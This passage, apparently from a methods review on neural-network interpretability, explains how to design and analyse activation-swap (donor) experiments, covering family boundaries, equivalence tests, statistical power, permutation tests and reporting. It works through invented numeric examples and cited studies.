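The effect of family boundaries is easiest to see when we know what a component contains. In this invented example, arithmetic problems are split equally between addition and subtraction, and half of each kind are written in symbols ("14 + 23") and half in words ("fourteen plus twenty-three"). The component carries only the notation. The model scores 0.90 with its own state or with any donor in the same notation, 0.30 with an arithmetic donor in the other notation, 0.10 with a history question as the donor, and 0.02 with random noise.

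| How the experimenter draws the families | Same-family | Cross-family | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and history | 0.60 | 0.10 | The matched source beats every donor |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.60 | 0.60 | It beats every donor, and the family makes no difference |
| Symbols and words | 0.90 | 0.30 | It beats cross-family donors only |
| Each combination of operation and notation | 0.90 | 0.50 | It beats cross-family donors only, by less |
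| Addition and subtraction, with all problems in symbols | 0.90 | 0.90 | It beats noise only |

The component and the model are the same in every row. The score is 0.60 whenever half of the donors use the other notation, since that is the average of 0.90 and 0.30. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the component distinguishes individual problems, while someone who saw only the last might conclude that it does nothing specific to the input.

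Widening a family adds donors that differ from the recipient in whatever the component carries, which can turn a tie into a win for the matched source, and narrowing the family can do the reverse. A family that contains only one problem guarantees a tie. A win is therefore stronger evidence of fine distinctions when the family is narrow, and a tie is more informative when the family is broad.

The range of problems matters as much as the boundaries between families. In the last row, the experimenter never varies the notation, so its effect could not be detected with any donor.

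### Crossing two groupings

An experimenter who suspects that notation matters can vary it separately from the operation. This produces four kinds of arithmetic donor instead of two.

| | Same notation | Different notation |
|---|---|---|
| **Same operation** | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| **Different operation** | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Changing the notation lowers the score by 0.60 whatever the operation, while changing the operation doesn't lower it. If the component carried the operation instead, the rows would differ and the columns would not. If it needed both to match, only the top-left score would be high. None of these cases requires the experimenter to decide in advance which grouping is the real family.

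Franco and colleagues translated their sentences into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced the circuits that mGPT, a multilingual model, used for each. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names, then by language within each order. A family of English prompts with mixed name orders would therefore have contained circuits further apart than those of an English prompt and its French translation. The model used largely the same components for every language but passed different signals between them, so recording only the components could have hidden the division by language.

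Crossing can separate only the features that the experimenter thinks of. Problems in words are also longer than problems in symbols, so the columns in the invented example might reflect length. Some combinations are also impossible. A prompt that asks for a capital city can't have a number as its correct answer, so an experimenter can't fully separate the task from the type of answer in that case.

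### Measuring similarity instead of assigning labels

Similarity often comes in degrees, but family labels treat every pair of inputs as either related or unrelated. For the four languages, Franco and colleagues compared the distance between circuits with published measures of how different the languages are. Circuit distance had a correlation of 0.83 with difference in grammar and 0.88 with difference in ancestry, and results were similar in Gemma-2 2B. Spanish and Portuguese circuits also mixed more than the others. The evidence is only suggestive because there are just six pairs of languages, but it fits a gradual scale better than four separate families.

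A donor experiment can measure the effect of such a scale directly. In another simulation, Dai and colleagues had a model use a donor recording to predict the motion of two balls joined by a spring and moving under outside forces. They kept the starting position and the forces fixed, used donors with five different masses, and calculated the true motion at each mass, which gave 25 combinations of donor and true motion. They did the same for drag and spring stiffness.

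Predictions were more accurate when the donor's value matched the value used to calculate the motion. The average advantage in squared error was 0.182 for mass, 0.030 for drag and 0.024 for stiffness, and it was positive in all three versions of the model. Here the experimenter doesn't have to decide whether two balls with slightly different masses belong to the same family, because the donor's mass is known.

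Most language tasks have no equivalent of mass, and a poor measure of distance can be worse than a label. Cheng and Zhang found that surface similarity between two tasks had almost no correlation with transfer between them (−0.05). Similarity between the model's internal states had a slightly stronger correlation (0.31). One similarity score for the capitals task and an emotion-classification task was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, yet nothing transferred between them. Internal similarity also has a built-in problem, because nearly identical states tend to tie regardless of what they contain.

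With a suitable measure of distance between inputs, the experimenter could test whether a family has a real boundary. They would find pairs of inputs that are equally far apart, some within one family and some across the boundary, and compare the effects of swapping them. If swaps across the boundary do more harm, the family captures something that the measure leaves out. If the harm is the same, distance explains the scores without the family label. Comparing ordinary same-family and cross-family donors can't settle this, because cross-family donors usually differ from the recipient in more ways.

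## When failing to beat same-family donors counts as a tie

Every interpretation of a tie assumes that the matched source and the same-family donors score about the same. Sometimes the only evidence for this is that the experiment found no statistically significant difference between them. A small or noisy experiment can easily fail to find one even when the recipient's own state works better.

### Significant against one donor but not the other

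In this invented experiment, a model attempts 200 problems. It solves 180 with its own states, 174 with states from other problems in the same family, and 168 with states from another family. The table shows how many problems the model solved with only one of the two sources.

| Comparison | Solved only with the first source | Solved only with the second | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
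| Matched and same-family | 12 | 6 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| Matched and cross-family | 15 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Same-family and cross-family | 12 | 6 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |

In the last row, replacing the matched source with a same-family donor reduces the number of problems solved by six, and replacing that donor with a cross-family one reduces it by another six. The evidence for instance information is therefore exactly as strong as the evidence for family information, and neither drop is significant by itself. Only the combined drop is significant, which is why the matched source significantly outperforms cross-family donors but not same-family ones. This pattern doesn't show that the component carries information about the family and none about the instance.

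*The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) describes the general error. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. Only the larger effect is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14. *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"* (Born, 2019) gives the p-value of that difference as 0.29. When Born presents these numbers to neuroscience students as the effects of two drugs, the vast majority usually vote that one drug is significantly better.

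Researchers make the same mistake in published papers. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles that reported such an effect in their titles. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested males and females separately and treated a result that was significant in only one sex as a sex difference. Only 48 reported a direct comparison that supported the title.

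For donor controls, the direct comparison is simple because the matched score cancels:

(matched − cross-family) − (matched − same-family) = same-family − cross-family

The experimenter should therefore subtract each recipient's score with a cross-family donor from its score with a same-family donor, and test the average difference. To test whether the family matters *more* than the instance, the experimenter needs a different contrast, 2 × same-family − matched − cross-family, which is zero in this example.

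### What 200 recipients can detect

Each problem contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the difference between two sources. In the invented experiment, these paired differences have a standard deviation of about 0.30, so their average has a standard error of 0.30/√200, or about 0.021.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the rule that the smallest effect an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors. An experiment would detect a true effect of 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, only half the time, and adding 0.84 raises that chance to 80%. Here the detectable effect is about 0.06. If the true instance effect were 0.03, the experiment would miss it about seven times in ten, and the experimenter would need 784 recipients for an 80% chance of detecting it.

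The observed effect is 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.07. The interval includes both no instance effect and an instance effect larger than the observed family step, so the result shows neither a tie nor an advantage.

### Testing for a tie

In an equivalence test, the experimenter chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and tries to reject the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. One must show that the difference is below the upper margin, and the other that it is above the lower margin.

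With each test at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. Running two tests doesn't require a correction. As *Multiple testing* (2026) points out, the true difference can't be too high and too low at once, so only one test could give a false positive.

The next table applies a margin of 0.05 to several possible results, again with a standard deviation of 0.30.

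| Observed instance effect | Recipients | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | −0.030 to 0.040 | −0.037 to 0.047 | A tie |
| 0.03 | 200 | −0.005 to 0.065 | −0.012 to 0.072 | Inconclusive |
| 0.06 | 200 | 0.025 to 0.095 | 0.018 to 0.102 | An advantage, but perhaps too small to matter |
| 0.10 | 200 | 0.065 to 0.135 | 0.058 to 0.142 | An advantage larger than the margin |
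| 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.009 to 0.031 | 0.007 to 0.033 | An advantage, but too small to matter |

Some researchers use fewer categories. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) declares a difference only if the whole interval lies outside the margins, so the result of 0.06 would be inconclusive under its rule. The last row shows a result that passes both the test for a difference and the test for equivalence, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) note in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* can happen with a large sample. In that case the component carries some information about the instance, but its effect on the score is negligible.

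Many experiments are too small to establish a tie whatever they find. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, calculate the chance of success when the two sources are truly equal. With the standard error treated as known, it is

2Φ(margin / standard error − 1.645) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a negative result means zero. With a margin of 0.05, the invented experiment would have only a 52% chance of confirming a perfect tie. With a margin below 0.035 it would have none, because even an observed difference of exactly zero would have too wide an interval. For paired differences with standard deviation s, an 80% chance requires

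n ≥ s²(1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

That is 309 recipients for a margin of 0.05 and about 1,930 for a margin of 0.02.

Knopov and Shvai apply their method to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed to show that the methods were equivalent. With only two training runs per method, the test had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, the test would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance.

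### Choosing the margin before seeing the scores

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model variants. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 and all ten with a margin of 0.03. Another design in the study was really different, with a loss lower by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025–0.041), but it would have counted as equivalent with the study's widest margin, 0.05.

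Researchers sometimes work backwards from their data and report the smallest margin it would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* does this but calls the results exclusion bounds, because they show which effects the data rule out but not whether the remaining effects matter. One of its bounds is 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper recommends treating that result as inconclusive.

A better margin is based on the claim under test. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle. If acidification would have to reach about 0.3 pH units to explain the loss, a margin of 0.1 is strict enough to exclude it as a sufficient explanation. In a donor experiment, the margin can be set relative to the component's total benefit. For example, removing LatentChem's latent tokens reduced performance on molecule descriptions by 0.0949. An experimenter might decide in advance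 that an instance effect below a tenth of that is negligible, which would give a margin of about 0.0095.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets its margin at twice a tolerance observed across layers. This bases the margin on measurement, but a difference close to measurement error can still matter to a theory.

### How an instance effect can stay hidden

Even a narrow interval around zero describes only the average score in one experiment. If a model solves nearly every recipient with any donor, the score is at its ceiling and can't show that the matched source is better. Including a donor that does lower the score checks for this problem.

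*Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (Marincat, 2026) provides a good example. Four language-model modules take turns applying an operation to a number from 0 to 16, and each passes its result to the next as a pair of vectors. Marincat took problems the model had answered correctly, so the matched score was 100% by construction, and replaced their messages with ones from other problems. Replacements that carried the same number also scored 100%, while those that carried a different number scored at most 6%, so the score could have fallen far below 100%.

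In a second model, whose modules could all read the whole problem, messages with the same number scored only 13–49%. Because the same test showed a large loss in this model, the tie in the first is much more convincing.

If recipients are limited to those the model already answers correctly, however, a donor can cause losses but never gains. In the invented experiment, this selection would leave 180 recipients, with 12 losses and no gains. The measured instance effect would rise from 0.03 to 0.067 and become significant, even though the model had not changed.

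Without such a selection, gains and losses can cancel, as they nearly did when Zhang and colleagues swapped latent tokens between exam questions. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Yang tested whether the design of a small network affected which of its parts improved during training. For one set of arithmetic problems, the overall contrast was only 0.019, the sum of −0.018 from narrower networks and +0.037 from wider ones.

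The measure of success may also be too coarse to detect a difference in content. Yang estimated how much certain frequencies in networks' internal states helped to predict the answer, and compared, in each of 12 pairs, a network that had learned to generalise with a control that had not. The frequencies' contribution increased more in the generalising network in all 12 pairs when measured by the probability of the correct answer, but in only 5 when measured by accuracy. In a donor experiment, a swap could similarly reduce the model's confidence in every answer without making any of them wrong.

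A tie can also occur when the recipient can get the information another way, such as by rereading the question, or when donors happen to share the recipient's answer. If half the same-family donors share it and do no harm, a true effect of 0.06 among the others will average 0.03 across all of them. Donors often share the recipient's answer on yes-or-no questions. Marincat's messages with the same number are the extreme case, since an experimenter who used only those donors would never have discovered that the number mattered.

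### Recipients and donors both vary

If each recipient gets a single donor, the result depends partly on the pairing. Averaging scores over several donors per recipient reduces this noise. In the invented experiment, if half the variance came from particular donor-recipient pairings, using five donors per recipient would lower the standard error from 0.021 to 0.016. The experimenter must average within each recipient first, because the 1,000 scores from 200 recipients with five donors each are not independent.

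Reusing a few donors causes the opposite problem. Suppose the 200 recipients share only ten donors, and some donors are generally more harmful than others, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between them. This variation accounts for 0.01 of the total variance of 0.09, and adding recipients doesn't reduce it. The standard error is then

√(0.08/200 + 0.01/10) ≈ 0.037

instead of 0.021. An interval that ignores the donors describes only those ten donors, not the family they represent.

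Knopov and Shvai simulated a similar problem in which both training runs and test items vary. When they resampled only the items, and differences between runs were large, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help because the method still ignored the variation between them. Resampling both runs and items raised the figure to 94–95% with five to eight runs, but only to 84% with two. Resampling is therefore unlikely to solve the problem for an experimenter with two or three donors.

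#### Permuting donors within families

A permutation test avoids some of these assumptions. The experimenter runs every recipient in a family with every member's state, including its own. For 20 families of ten problems, this takes 2,000 runs. The observed statistic is the average score when every recipient has its own state. The experimenter then reshuffles the states many times within each family and counts how often the reshuffled average is at least as high:

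p = (1 + number of reshuffles at least as high) / (1 + number of reshuffles)

Each reshuffle uses every recipient and every state exactly once. A hard recipient or a generally harmful state therefore affects every average equally, and the averages can differ only because of the pairing. Shuffling across families would test a different hypothesis, because the matched source could then do better just by coming from the right family.

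Derangements, which are reshuffles where no state returns to its own recipient, are the right choice for estimating the size of the gap, but using only derangements in the test can invalidate the p-value. As *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) explains, an ordinary permutation test requires the set of reshuffles to form a group, which must include the arrangement that moves nothing. Derangements exclude that arrangement. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) warns that a test without a group can be much too strict or too lenient. The simplest solution is to use all within-family permutations for the test. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) gives a corrected formula for experimenters who need a restricted set.

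#### Accidental self-donation

Self-donation can happen even without a shuffle. Marincat chose donors by the number they carried, and the recipient's own problem carries the right number, so it could be chosen as a donor. An audit found that 11 of 1,440 same-number transplants came from the recipient's own problem, with at most three in any group of 120. Removing them changed no score by more than 0.007.

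Self-donation did little damage because it shrinks the measured gap only in proportion to its share of the pairs, which was under 1% overall. Marincat identified problems by their content (the operations, the starting number and the wording) rather than by their position in a list. This is safer because a dataset may contain the same problem twice, and a derangement of the list could make one copy the other's donor.

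### When recipients differ more than donors

Some recipients are so much harder than others that the differences between recipients outweigh those between donors. Truong and Phan (2026) met this problem in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, where the donors and recipients were whole networks instead of inputs. They trained five image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They translated the final layer of each network so that it could read the internal states of each of the others, which gave 20 pairs, and summarised each pair's output scores in a "fingerprint". They then tested whether a fingerprint made from new images was closest to the one from the correct donor.

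They first modelled the translation error E for donor i and recipient j as a sum of separate effects:

E = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, α the donor's effect, β the recipient's effect, and γ any effect specific to the pair. The separate donor and recipient effects explained 75.5% of the variance. With nine free parameters for 20 values, some of that fit is automatic, but the model also predicted held-out pairs reasonably well.

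Truong and Phan then corrected each recipient's fingerprints by subtracting the average fingerprint of its four donors. The median margin between the correct donor and the nearest wrong one rose from 0.0061 to 1.1187. The correction removed a component that all the fingerprints at one recipient shared, which was much larger than the differences between donors. It didn't create those differences, since the correct donor was the closest match in all 20 cases both before and after.

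The donor effect may still be small despite the rise, because the distance depends only on direction. Once their average is subtracted, four fingerprints must point in different directions, however small the differences between them. The choice of measure also mattered. When Truong and Phan built the fingerprints from accuracy alone, they identified the correct donor in 25% of cases, the chance rate.

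When the donors are inputs, the easiest correction is to compare the matched and same-family scores within each recipient. In the invented experiment, treating them as two unrelated groups would raise the standard error from 0.021 to 0.032. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) recorded individual outcomes in each condition but didn't link them across conditions, so it could not run a paired test and calls its claim of equivalence only suggestive.

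The average an experimenter subtracts should also exclude the score being tested. If it includes the matched source along with four donors, the matched source's advantage shrinks by a fifth. Truong and Phan found a similar leak in their own code, but fixing it barely changed their margins.

Recipient effects can also make donors look unequal. Marincat exchanged messages between two models and counted how often the recipient gave the answer that the donor's number implied. At the last exchange between modules, this happened 65% of the time in one direction and 27.5% in the other. But the recipient in the 27.5% direction followed even its own messages from other problems only 42.5% of the time, while the other model always followed its own. Dividing each score by its recipient's baseline gives about 65% in both directions. Marincat warns that this ratio doesn't formally separate donor and recipient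 effects, but the ratio suggests that most of the asymmetry came from the recipients.

### An order for the tests

Testing several grades gives chance several opportunities to produce a false positive. The following order keeps the overall risk at 5%:

1. Confirm that self-swaps leave the output unchanged.
2. Test the matched source against the random source at the 5% level. If there is no significant difference, stop.
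3. Test the instance step (matched − same-family) and the family step (same-family − cross-family), each at the 2.5% level.
4. If either step is not significant, test it for equivalence at the 2.5% level, which means checking whether its 95% interval lies inside the margins.

The equivalence tests need no extra correction. The true size of a step can't be both zero and outside the margins, so at most one of its tests can give a false positive. With two steps at 2.5% each, the total chance of a false positive is at most 5%.

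Yang uses a similar gate before the main tests. In one experiment, the plan required 9 of 12 networks to show the behaviour in question, but only 7 did, so Yang listed the next hypothesis as "not tested" instead of reporting a null result. For tests that pass the gate, Yang uses Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than a fixed 2.5% threshold. With two tests, the smaller p-value must be below 2.5%, and if it is, the larger need only be below 5%.

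Another valid method is to test the most distant donors first and move to closer ones only after a significant result. Each test can then use the full 5% significance level, but the method assumes that closer donors do less harm. When Darade and Thorat's arithmetic problems are grouped by number and base, cross-family donors are harmless, so testing would have stopped there and missed the effect within families.

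### What a reader needs to know

To tell a tie from an inconclusive result, a reader needs the estimated difference with its interval, the margin, and when and why the experimenter chose that margin. The numbers of recipients, distinct donors and families also matter, as do the rule for assigning donors and the result of a check for self-donation. The report should also give the smallest detectable effect. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues note that their transfer test had 80% power only for advantages of at least 0.013–0.026, depending on the model. Linked results for each recipient would let readers count the gains and losses.

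The wording should match what the data rule out. In another experiment, Marincat tested whether models learned a new task better when they kept their trained communication parts than when they started with new ones. The plan required an advantage of 0.10, and none of the four comparisons reached it. Differences in final accuracy ranged from −0.042 to +0.025. Marincat reports no large benefit rather than "a replicated null" because small effects remain possible.

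For the invented experiment, the report might read: "Same-family donors lowered accuracy by 0.03 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.07), making 12 of 200 answers wrong and correcting 6. The interval includes both zero and values above the 0.05 margin we set in advance, so the result is inconclusive."
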